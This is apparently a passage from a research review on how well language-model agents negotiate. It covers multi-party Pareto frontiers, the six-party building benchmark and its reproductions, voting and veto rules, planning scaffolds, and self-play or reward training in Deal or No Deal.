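Fry, Firestone and Williams reached a similar conclusion about people decades earlier. *Negotiation Process and Outcome of Stranger Dyads and Dating Couples* (1983) compared dating couples with mixed-sex pairs of strangers and found that the couples reached agreements with lower joint value. The couples presumably cared more about each other, but that seems to have made them settle before they found a better deal.

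Curhan, Neale and colleagues (2008) call this pattern relational accommodation. In a simulated job negotiation, people placed in an egalitarian organization reached less efficient contracts than people placed in a hierarchical one, but felt better about the relationship afterward. That may be a sensible trade-off for two people who will work together for years. The agents in the MIT competition got no comparable benefit. The organizers had agents rate their satisfaction in a questionnaire, and among agreed rental deals, the partners of the warmest agents scored only about 0.03 points higher than the partners of the coldest. The average score was about 5.6.

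Concern for the other side can help negotiators find joint gains. *Influence of Social Motives on Integrative Negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) combined the results of 28 studies. Negotiators who cared about both sides' outcomes solved more problems together and reached higher joint gains than selfish ones, but not when they had little reason to resist yielding.

The supply contract shows why holding out can help. If each party refuses to sign for less than 65 points, that rules out both the midpoint split, which gives each 50, and the version with the earliest date, which gives each 55. The only contracts left make all or nearly all of the trade between delivery and warranty. Two friendly negotiators with that minimum have to keep looking, whereas without one they can stop at the midpoint and feel that they have been fair. But if both hold out for 75 points, they cannot reach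 a deal, because no contract gives both sides that much.

The competition loosely tests whether the same combination helps language models. Prompts that scored high on both warmth and dominance did not create noticeably more value per agreed deal than other prompts. But a prompt could earn a high dominance rating for extreme opening offers or bluffing, neither of which makes an agent hold out for a better package. A closer test would give agents a minimum score to reach, vary it independently of the prompt's friendliness, and compare the joint gain in the agreed deals.

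## Negotiations among three or more agents

When a third party joins a negotiation, a change that helps two of them may hurt the third. Fewer changes therefore benefit everyone, and the Pareto frontier tends to include more of the possible deals. The voting rule also starts to matter, because it determines whose refusal can block a deal. The larger frontier and the voting rule both make it harder to tell from an agreement whether the agents looked for joint gains.

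### Why the frontier grows

Suppose a carrier joins the buyer and seller in the supply contract. It gets 75 points for slow delivery and 25 for the latest start date, and doesn't care about the warranty:

Carrier's payoff = 75(1 − *d*) + 25(1 − *s*)

Splitting every issue gives each of the three parties 50 points. The buyer and seller would still both prefer the (70, 70) contract, but it leaves the carrier with nothing. No other contract improves on the split for all three either, because whatever the terms:

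2 × buyer's payoff + seller's payoff + 1.2 × carrier's payoff = 210

Any change that helped one agent and hurt none would raise this sum. Because the sum is the same for every contract, no such change exists, and every possible contract is on the frontier. With five levels for each issue, the frontier grows from nine of the 125 contracts to all 125.

Adding a party to a negotiation tends to put more of the possible deals on the Pareto frontier. A deal already on the frontier can drop off only if some other deal is exactly as good for every existing party. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, measured this effect in optimization problems with several goals, each of which can stand for one party's payoff. If the parties' preferences are independent, one of two random deals dominates the other with probability 1/2^(*m* − 1), where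 *m* is the number of parties, which gives one half for two parties and one in 32 for six. In random problems with ten yes-or-no choices, less than 5 percent of the options were on the frontier with two goals, about half with seven, and more than 99 percent with 20.

The frontier rate therefore becomes less informative as more parties join. The total payoff can still vary widely, from 110 to 190 points in the example.

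If any two of the three parties can bind the third, the buyer and seller can sign the (70, 70) contract over the carrier's objection. If all three must agree and the carrier can get 30 points elsewhere, the carrier will reject that contract, but the midpoint split can pass.

### A six-party building project

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023; NeurIPS 2024) is the best-known test of language models in negotiations among three or more agents. It adapts a classroom exercise in which a company that wants to build a sports complex on the coast negotiates with a ministry that would help pay for it, an environmental group, a labor union, neighboring cities and the local governor. The five issues, such as the size of the grant and the location, have three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals.

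Each party has a private table of points and a threshold, which serves as its reservation value. A deal passes if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry. The company opens with its ideal deal, the agents speak in random order for 24 rounds, and the company makes the final proposal. If that proposal fails, each party normally gets its threshold score.

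By the original count, 55 of the 720 deals pass, and 12 of those satisfy all six parties. GPT-4 agents ended with a passing deal in 81 percent of games and with one that satisfied everyone in 33 percent. GPT-3.5 agents did so in 20 and 8 percent. A deal chosen at random would pass about 8 percent of the time, so GPT-4 did much better than chance. The share of games in which GPT-4 agents found a deal acceptable to everyone fell from 90 percent with three parties to 81 percent with four, 66 percent with five and 33 percent with six.

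### Finding an acceptable deal and improving one

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam later reran the experiment and examined the game. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, calculated that 705 of the 720 deals (98 percent) are on the frontier if every deal keeps its scores. That is far more than would be likely if the six parties' preferences were independent, presumably because the designers gave the parties opposing interests.

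The walk-away rule shrinks the frontier, because a deal that fails gives each party only its threshold score. García and colleagues write that every acceptable deal dominates that outcome, but this is true only of deals that satisfy all six parties. A deal that satisfies five leaves the sixth below its threshold. Failure is still not on the frontier, because deals that satisfy all six exist. The table shows how many acceptable deals remain on the frontier in the original game and in three others that Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote.

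| Game | Acceptable deals | On the frontier | Average score per party, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 77 | 62 (81%) | 51.5 to 69.8 |
| Game 1 | 57 | 47 (82%) | 56.3 to 72.3 |
| Game 2 | 66 | 50 (76%) | 46.5 to 66.3 |
| Game 3 | 89 | 34 (38%) | 54.2 to 85.7 |

García and colleagues found 77 acceptable deals in the base game after correcting what they describe as a bug, so the percentages depend partly on how one applies the rules. Their conclusion that nearly all acceptable deals are on the frontier is roughly right for three of the games but wrong for Game 3, where most acceptable deals could be improved for at least one agent without hurting any other.

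In the base game, a random acceptable deal is on the frontier 81 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent in the two-party scenarios of *Mind or Message?*. Agents that reach an acceptable deal in the base game have therefore usually reached the frontier without trying to. Their success shows that they can find one of the few acceptable packages, but it is little evidence of whether they can improve one.

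If the aim is to raise the total score, agents have a reason to keep improving a deal once it is acceptable, although García and colleagues argue that they have no collective reason to do so. In the base game, the average acceptable deal gives each party 60.5 points and the best gives 69.8. The better deal may leave some parties worse off, but reporting the total would at least distinguish agents that stop at the first acceptable deal from agents that keep looking.

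The game also requires less negotiation than it seems to. Only the company's agent decides on the final deal, and a program works out the other parties' votes from their thresholds. García and colleagues had that agent write a proposal alone, using only the public description of the parties and issues. GPT-4o mini succeeded in nine of ten games this way, compared with eight of ten when all six agents talked. The description makes many preferences easy to guess, such as an environmental group's opposition to permanent harm to sea lions. Abdelnabi and colleagues had found that GPT-4 correctly guessed 61 percent of the other parties' preferred options before any conversation.

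Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, added a simple program for comparison. In this program, each party in turn takes the latest deal and changes issues in its own favor, in random order, until the deal meets its threshold. The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of games that ended with a passing deal, and the second is the percentage that satisfied all six parties.

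| Game | Simple program | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 63 / 47 | 81 / 33 | 55 / 5 | 80 / 0 | 85 / 0 |
| Game 1 | 79 / 70 | 65 / 10 | 35 / 5 | 25 / 5 | 80 / 30 |
| Game 2 | 68 / 58 | 70 / 40 | 15 / 15 | 40 / 40 | 30 / 15 |
| Game 3 | 83 / 82 | 86 / 81 | 55 / 55 | 0 / 0 | 80 / 80 |

None of these models beat the program at satisfying all six parties in any of the games. But the program has an advantage, because its parties each change the deal directly instead of having to persuade the company. GPT-4's scores may also be a little high, because the original scoring code lowered the company's threshold by 10 points and counted an earlier proposal when the final one was unreadable.

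The models' ranking changes from game to game. Mistral-Small did much better than GPT-4o mini in the base game but failed every time in Game 3. With 20 games per cell, small differences could be chance, but that difference is too large to be. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't support a general ranking of negotiating ability.

The second figure in each cell is more informative than the first. In the base game, a random choice among the 55 passing deals would satisfy all six parties 22 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B reached 17 passing deals in 20 games, and every one left at least one party below its threshold. Two open-weight models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 reached passing deals in 95 and 90 percent of games, and more than half of those deals satisfied all six parties. So some models can find the rarer deals that satisfy every party, but these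 results don't show that they improved a deal that was already acceptable to all.

### Trading chips among three players

Qian and colleagues designed a three-player trading game that avoids the enlarged Pareto frontier. Each player starts with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for each of the other colors. On each of nine turns, one player offers some chips of one color for some of another. If both other players accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

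Each trade changes the holdings of only two players, so the third loses nothing directly. Each contract in the larger markets that Liu and colleagues study also changes only two players' holdings. In the three-player game, the green chips work like money, so if the players have enough of them, any allocation below the largest possible total value is off the frontier, as in a two-party deal with a price. The share of joint gain is therefore a good measure of efficiency even with three players.

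Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people online, paid them according to their gains, and gave language models the same starting positions. In the version with three colors, GPT-4o achieved 62 percent of the largest possible joint gain and people 59 percent, a negligible difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, achieving 42 to 45 percent across the versions with two, three and four colors. Both models date from May 2024.

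GPT-4o and the people got similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one. Many of the models' offers would have left the proposer worse off. The other models usually accepted.

Generous trades can raise or lower the joint gain. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to its owner and 90 cents to someone else, moving it adds 70 cents to the joint gain at any price. But suppose a player offers five red chips for one green chip. Red chips are worth 60 cents each to the proposer and 40 cents each to the recipient, and the green chip is worth 50 cents to both. The recipient gains $1.50 and accepts, but the proposer loses $2.50, so the joint gain falls by a dollar. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show whether trades raised the joint gain. Generous early trades also used up chips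 that the models could have traded on better terms later.

The Bayesian agents, which learn from each acceptance or refusal, were the most efficient players, capturing 74 to 80 percent of the possible gain. They offer the trade with the highest expected profit and accept any trade that benefits them. They asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused. Because they never offer or accept a trade at a loss, every trade between two of them raises the total gain. When refused, they lose only a turn and learn about the other players' values. In the MIT competition, the whole deal was lost when a partner walked away, which may be why bargaining hard worked so much worse there.

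### Holding out when someone else wants no deal

Refusals are more dangerous when a deal needs several votes. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026), five agents negotiated a series of 20 projects. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. A package needed four of the five votes, and the agents had up to 15 rounds to find one. Each project had 1,024 possible packages, of which seven to ten met the thresholds of all four honest agents.

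A deal can pass with one party voting against it, so if the saboteur votes no, each honest party has a veto. This was a serious problem for the study's two main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, because the researchers had told one or two of the honest agents to bargain hard.

In some conditions, the agents rated their trust in each other agent after every project and carried the scores into the next project. The table gives the percentage of projects that ended in agreement when the agents chose their own criteria for trust. Each figure comes from 200 negotiations.

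| Model and group | No trust scores | Scores | Scores and advice on using them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 45.0 | 68.5 |

The two groups used different payoffs, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of removing a hard bargainer. With two hard bargainers, the agents singled out the saboteur in their scores in at least 82.5 percent of assessments by the fifth project. Seeing the scores did not significantly raise agreement for either model, but advice on using them helped Grok by as much as 23 points. Random scores with the same advice produced no clear gain, so the content of the scores mattered.

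Many of the failed negotiations fell one vote short of agreement. With trust scores and two hard bargainers, about 90 percent of Gemini's failed negotiations included an honest proposal that all the honest parties could have accepted but that the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected. For Grok, the figure was up to 48 percent. One agent turned down a package worth 77 points to it in the hope of getting 92. The agents that held out had usually identified the saboteur, but they recognized in only 0.8 percent of these cases that their own vote was decisive.

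Sarker and colleagues report agreement rates and surplus (points above the threshold) but not the frontier. With trust scores and advice, Grok's average surplus rose only because more deals closed. Dividing average surplus by the agreement rate gives 18.9 points per honest party in each agreed deal without trust scores, and 18.7 with scores and advice. In the groups with one hard bargainer, the figure falls from 12.9 to 12.4.

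DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, both with reasoning switched on, already reached agreement about 95 percent of the time without trust scores, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

### Vetoes and missed proposals

A veto can protect a party from a bad deal, but it can't put a better one to the vote. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, a study from November, tested this with three agents who each represent a group. One agent asks for a plan, another chooses the single plan that goes to a vote, and all three vote. In one of the games, the choices were:

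| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Joint payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| No deal | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

The requesting party voted no, and because a deal required unanimity, everyone got the "no deal" payoffs. The three plans other than "no deal" are all on the Pareto frontier, and the vetoed plan has the highest joint payoff. Neither being on the frontier nor having a high joint payoff shows that the vetoed plan leaves one party nine points worse off than no deal. The proposer also misjudged its own interest, since the other compromise would have given it 57 points instead of 41.

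Ali first compared voting rules using GPT-4.1, in 12 games where three groups had conflicting interests, each played under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 final offers passed, and all 15 reduced at least one group's points. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited every group. Each group's veto prevented such losses, but the other 22 negotiations ended with no deal, although every menu contained a plan that would have benefited all three groups.

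The main experiment used Qwen3-Next-80B in 60 new games that required unanimity and had the same structure as the example. Ali ran each game twice from the same request, and both times the proposer saw all the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three yes votes. In one version, it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, which it could have worked out from the table. Adding this count raised the number of agreements that helped everyone from 6 to 31 out of 60 (up 42 percentage points, with an interval from 19 to 59).

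The proposer may have learned only to pick a plan marked with a three, so the improvement doesn't show that it had started to take the votes into account. Two of the four plans in each game helped everyone, so a random choice would have put such a plan to the vote about half the time. The model did no better than that with the counts, and far worse without them.

The voters made no such mistakes in either version. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have hurt it. In all 60 games, that party had also asked for a plan that benefited all three groups, so the proposer could have offered a mutual gain every time by putting the request to a vote.

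## What training and added planning steps change

The count that Ali added to the proposer's prompt led to many more agreements that helped everyone, even though the model could have worked it out from the payoff table. If a model improves when prompted to take a step it could have taken anyway, it had the ability but wasn't using it. Training changes the model itself, and what the model learns depends on whether it is rewarded for its own payoff, the joint payoff or reaching any deal.

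### A record and a plan

Zhu and colleagues tested a scaffold with two modules on the job-offer negotiation. The negotiating model runs both modules before each message, and the other side never sees their output.

The first module keeps a record of the negotiation. It lists where each side stands on every issue and the best complete package the other side has offered so far. It also rates how much each issue matters to the other side. An issue rates high if the other side calls it a priority or keeps resisting concessions on it, and low if the other side concedes easily. The model has to mark each rating as stated by the other side or as a hypothesis.

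The second module reads the record and writes a plan for the turn, with a goal, possible trades, tactics and a draft package. Its prompt includes advice to concede issues that matter little to the agent and a lot to the other side, and to resist any offer worse than the other side's best so far. Tests of the scaffold therefore measure the effect of this advice together with that of the extra steps.

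The table shows results for six of the 13 models, each negotiating with a copy of itself, and the totals for all 13. The last column counts runs without a verified deal as zero.

| Model | Share of joint gain, verified deals | Verified deals (of 20) | Share of joint gain, all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% → 96.2% | 19 → 15 | 81% → 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% → 90.3% | 19 → 20 | 76% → 90% |
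| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2% → 93.4% | 18 → 18 | 76% → 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% → 89.5% | 18 → 16 | 72% → 72% |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% → 97.0% | 19 → 19 | 91% → 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% → 94.8% | 20 → 18 | 95% → 85% |
| All 13 models | 85.8% → 91.6% | 240 → 222 (of 260) | 79% → 78% |

Among verified deals, the first four models in the table improved significantly with the scaffold, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash and ERNIE 4.5. The strongest models had little room to improve. With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the business students, and five did significantly better, compared with three without it.

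The scaffold also reduced the number of verified deals, and the average share of joint gain across all runs hardly changed. Grok 3 made much better deals but fewer of them, so its overall average fell. Reporting errors may account for some of the missing deals. When different models negotiated over several issues, the scaffold made some of them worse at calculating their own payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80.0 to 56.8 percent, perhaps because the record and plan gave it more text to keep track of.

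Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest success. It reached a verified deal in every run, and its median deal rose from 80.0 to 94.4 percent of the joint gain. It could evidently find better contracts than the ones it had agreed to before.

### Which module makes the difference

Zhu and colleagues also ran 12 of the models with the record but no plan. The next table shows how often a randomly chosen deal made with the added modules had a larger joint gain than one made without them. Ties count as half, so 50 percent means no effect.

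| Model | Record only | Record and plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | 61% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 82% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 94% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 45% |

Writing down the other side's priorities made little difference for Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 3 until they also had to plan an offer. This fits the car-sale experiment, in which agents knew what their partners wanted but often got little in return for their concessions. Grok 4.1 Fast seems to have needed only to write down the priorities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved significantly when it only wrote them down, but not when it also planned an offer, so planning may have hurt it.

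The record alone significantly helped three models, and the record and plan together helped six. Those counts don't prove that adding the plan generally improves on the record alone, because the researchers compared each version only with the unaided model. They also didn't test the plan alone, so it's unclear whether planning would work by itself.

Liu and colleagues tested a simpler partner model in their marketplace tasks. Before each message, the agent estimates the other side's reservation value, guesses its tactics and states a strategy. When they removed this step from Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, its score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets.

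The step seems to help, but this is weak evidence about joint gain. It covers the other side's price limit, not the terms that side cares about most. The score also rises when negotiators reach a deal, divide the gain equally or finish early. If an extra one in ten two-party negotiations had failed, that alone would explain the 3.5-point drop.

### Why a plan helped and a trade template did not

The template that Cosentino and colleagues added to the car sale also told agents to trade concessions, but it didn't bring deals closer to the frontier. Neither study tried the other's prompts, so the reasons for the difference are partly guesswork.

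One likely reason is that the template handles a single exchange, while the plan ends in a draft of the whole package. In the car sale, two sensible trades conflicted when both sides made demands about the trade-in allowance. An agent with a record of every issue could have noticed the conflict and looked for something else to ask for. Job-offer agents could also calculate what a package was worth, whereas the car agents knew only which terms were critical, important or flexible.

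The starting points differed as well. The car agents already had instructions to trade, and both models wrote out their reasoning before each offer. Among the job-offer models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and o4-mini also reason before they answer, and none clearly benefited from the scaffold. The scaffold did help GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers. The scaffold may therefore supply a step that reasoning models already take. But o4-mini's average rose by eight points, which could be a real improvement that 20 runs were too few to confirm.

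### One game under three rewards

An early training experiment shows how much the reward matters. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), copies of GPT-3.5 played Deal or No Deal, dividing books, hats and balls. After every 500 games, the researchers kept the conversations with above-average scores, trained the model on them and started again, for up to ten rounds. If *X* is a player's own points and *Y* is its partner's, then:

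Reward = *X* + *λY*

With *λ* = 0, each player is rewarded only for its own points, as in the original game. With *λ* = 1, each is rewarded for the two players' total, and with *λ* = −1, for its margin over the other player.

Before training, copies of GPT-3.5 agreed in only 6.8 percent of games. The table shows the results after training with each of the first two rewards. The last column is the frontier rate over all games divided by the agreement rate.

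| Reward | Partner | Agreed | On frontier, all games | On frontier, agreed deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own points | Copy | 96.4% | 46.0% | 48% |
| Own points | People | 76.5% | 49.0% | 64% |
| Joint points | Copy | 91.0% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Joint points | People | 64.0% | 38.0% | 59% |

Models trained to maximize their own points went from an average of 0.4 points per game to 5.8. Almost all of the gain came from reaching deals more often. Dividing by the agreement rate gives about 6 points per player per deal both before and after training, though the figure from before training is based on few deals. An even split is worth 5 points, and the best divisions average 7.5.

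When models were trained to maximize the two sides' combined points, nearly every deal between copies of the same model was on the frontier. That advantage disappeared when the models negotiated with people, who were also scored on the combined total. The models had apparently learned to find efficient divisions with their copies but couldn't do so as reliably with new partners. Models trained to beat their partners learned to reach agreement with copies of themselves, but they didn't improve against GPT-4.

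Liao and colleagues conclude that the models learned to follow the rules and stopped inventing items, but didn't learn higher-level strategy. A second result supports this. Training GPT-3.5 on 300 successful conversations between people raised its average score against itself from 0.4 to 5.3, nearly as much as self-play did.

### Training on an agent's own payoff

Later work trained models that could already negotiate. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025, revised 2026), Jiang, Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to bargain with a fixed copy of the original model. They collected 400 conversations and used them to train a predictor that estimates the agent's final payoff from the conversation so far and a possible reply. They then trained the agent to write replies with high predicted payoffs, and repeated the whole process four times. This method can therefore reward a question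 about priorities immediately if such questions tend to lead to good deals later.

The reward is the agent's own payoff, reduced by 10 percent for each turn the parties take. The table compares this training with a method that told the model only whether each conversation ended in agreement. The scores come from scenarios not used in training.

| Game | Untrained | Trained to agree | Trained on own payoff |
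| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Job offer, five issues | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Project agreement, five issues | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Dividing a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

In the job offer game, a score of 1 means the agent got its ideal contract in the first turn. In the other games, it means the agent got half of everything it could get, in the first turn.

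Rewarding the agent's payoff worked better than rewarding agreement in every game here except the one over camping supplies. That exception makes sense because an agent that learns to close deals in that game gets most of what is available. About a third of the untrained agents' camping negotiations had failed, and trading adds at most a sixth to the total from an even split.

These scores don't show whether the joint gain rose, because Jiang and colleagues don't report the partner's payoff. In the money game, the agent must have gained mainly at its partner's expense, because any deal only divides a fixed sum and the untrained agents already reached agreement 94 percent of the time. Yet the agent's payoff before the deduction for delay rose more in this game and the camping game than in the other four.

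In the games with several issues, the trained agent showed a mixture of creating and claiming value. Jiang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 compare 300 pairs of conversations from before and after training. In Deal or No Deal, the trained agent traded across types of item in 80.3 percent of conversations, up from 72.3, and more often used what its partner had told it. It revealed its own item values in 57.0 percent of conversations, down from 71.3. In the job offer game, where the agent played the recruiter, it made more of its concessions on issues the candidate cared about and held firm on its own top priorities.

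The trained agent lost little by keeping its own values secret, because its partner kept volunteering information. If both sides learned to keep their values secret, they might find it harder to identify trades that benefit both. Training both sides and reporting both payoffs would show whether that happens.

The project agreement shows more clearly how much joint gain remained. Jiang and colleagues generated its payoffs so that the first option on each of the five issues is best for both parties, which means one package gives each side its maximum of 100 points. Even if agreed in the last turn, that package would score about 0.7 after the deduction for delay. The trained agents averaged less than this, so they must often have settled for something worse for both sides. Their prompt may have encouraged this because it described the other party's preferences as probably opposed to their own.

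### Three books, a hat and two balls

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the effect of training with one Deal or No Deal scenario. There are three books, one hat and two balls. To the agent in training, each book and each ball is worth 2 points and the hat is worth nothing. To its partner, the hat is worth 6, each ball is worth 2 and the books are worth nothing. If the agent gets *b* books, *h* hats and *k* balls, then:

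Agent's payoff = 2*b* + 2*k*

Partner's payoff = 6(1 − *h*) + 2(2 − *k*)

Joint payoff = 10 + 2*b* − 6*h*

Both sides value the balls equally, so how they divide them changes each side's score but not the total. The total reaches its maximum of 16 points when the agent gets all the books and its partner gets the hat. Three of the 24 possible divisions do this, with payoffs (agent first) of (10, 6), (8, 8) and (6, 10). The average total over all 24 is 10.

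Before training, the agent asked about its partner's preferences and then offered the hat in return for the books and both balls. That proposal was already efficient, with 10 points for the agent and 6 for its partner. The partner replied with a formal proposal that, read literally, gave itself the books and gave the agent the hat and the balls. This would have been the worst possible division, with 4 points for the agent and none for the partner. The partner had probably confused the two labels. The agents spent the remaining turns recalculating scores, failed to agree and got nothing.

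After four rounds of training, the agent offered to keep the books and one ball and give its partner the hat and the other ball. The partner accepted at once, and each got 8 points.

The joint payoff rose from 0 to 16 because the pair closed a deal. Training didn't teach the agent to see the trade, since it had proposed one from the start. Its offer was also more generous than before, although its reward counted only its own points. But the second conversation began differently, with the partner volunteering that the hat and one ball would be enough, which made an acceptable offer easy to find.

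### Whether the gains carry over

An agent that trains with a single partner may learn habits that work only with that partner. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 Deal or No Deal scenarios. Some agents trained against a fixed model, and others trained in pairs where both sides kept changing and each was rewarded only for its own points. Each agent then negotiated with models it hadn't met in training.

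The table gives results for agents built on Qwen3.5-9B. Own payoff is a percentage of what the agent would get by taking everything, and joint payoff is a percentage of the best possible total. Both exclude negotiations that ended without a deal.

| How the agent trained | Partner in the test | Agreed | Own payoff | Joint payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against a fixed Qwen3.5-9B | Training partner | 89.7% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
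| | GLM-5.2 | 79.4% | 36.2% | 74.1% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.6% | 32.2% | 75.0% |
| Against a fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | Training partner | 86.4% | 61.2% | 87.3% |
| | GLM-5.2 | 88.4% | 59.1% | 84.8% |
| In a changing pair, first agent | Training partner | 97.4% | 56.1% | 89.2% |
| | GLM-5.2 | 94.8% | 58.7% | 85.4% |
| In a changing pair, second agent | Training partner | 97.4% | 81.1% | 89.2% |
| | GLM-5.2 | 92.9% | 67.3% | 85.8% |

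The agent trained against a fixed Qwen model learned to take about three quarters of its maximum payoff from that partner. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, it took less than a third and failed to reach agreement much more often, but the joint payoff of the deals it did reach fell by only about three points.

Agents trained in a changing pair closed more deals with GLM-5.2 than the agent trained against DeepSeek did, but their deals were hardly more efficient. With failed negotiations counted as zero, they achieved about 80 percent of the best total, compared with 75 percent for the DeepSeek-trained agent. The untrained models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved 94.3 percent in the deals they made with each other. The much smaller trained agents reached agreement more often than that pair, but their deals left more of the possible total unclaimed.

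A high joint payoff with a strong partner is also weak evidence of the trained agent's own skill. One of the smaller agents, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, reached 88.9 percent of the best possible total in its deals with DeepSeek. It reached only 46.6 percent with a copy of itself, well below the roughly two thirds that an even split would earn. DeepSeek was probably finding most of the good trades. Wang and colleagues don't report how the untrained small models performed, so it's unclear how much training improved the deals.

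Giving both sides the same reward can teach them habits that raise their shared score but don't work with other partners. This happened in Wang and colleagues' second task, in which a sales agent phones a customer and asks to stay in touch through the messaging app WeChat. A language model judged the conversations and set the rewards. The sales agent trained with a shared reward succeeded at least once in three calls with 38.0 percent of simulated customers, compared with 89.6 percent when each side had its own reward. A similar problem may explain why Liao and colleagues' cooperative models were very efficient with copies of themselves but much less so with people.

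It is unknown whether any of this training carries over to a different game. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and tested it on new scenarios from the same game, and neither of the other two studies tested a trained agent on a different game. Training should also help on contracts with unfamiliar issues if the agent learned to search for joint gains in general, but probably not if it learned only how to close deals in Deal or No Deal.
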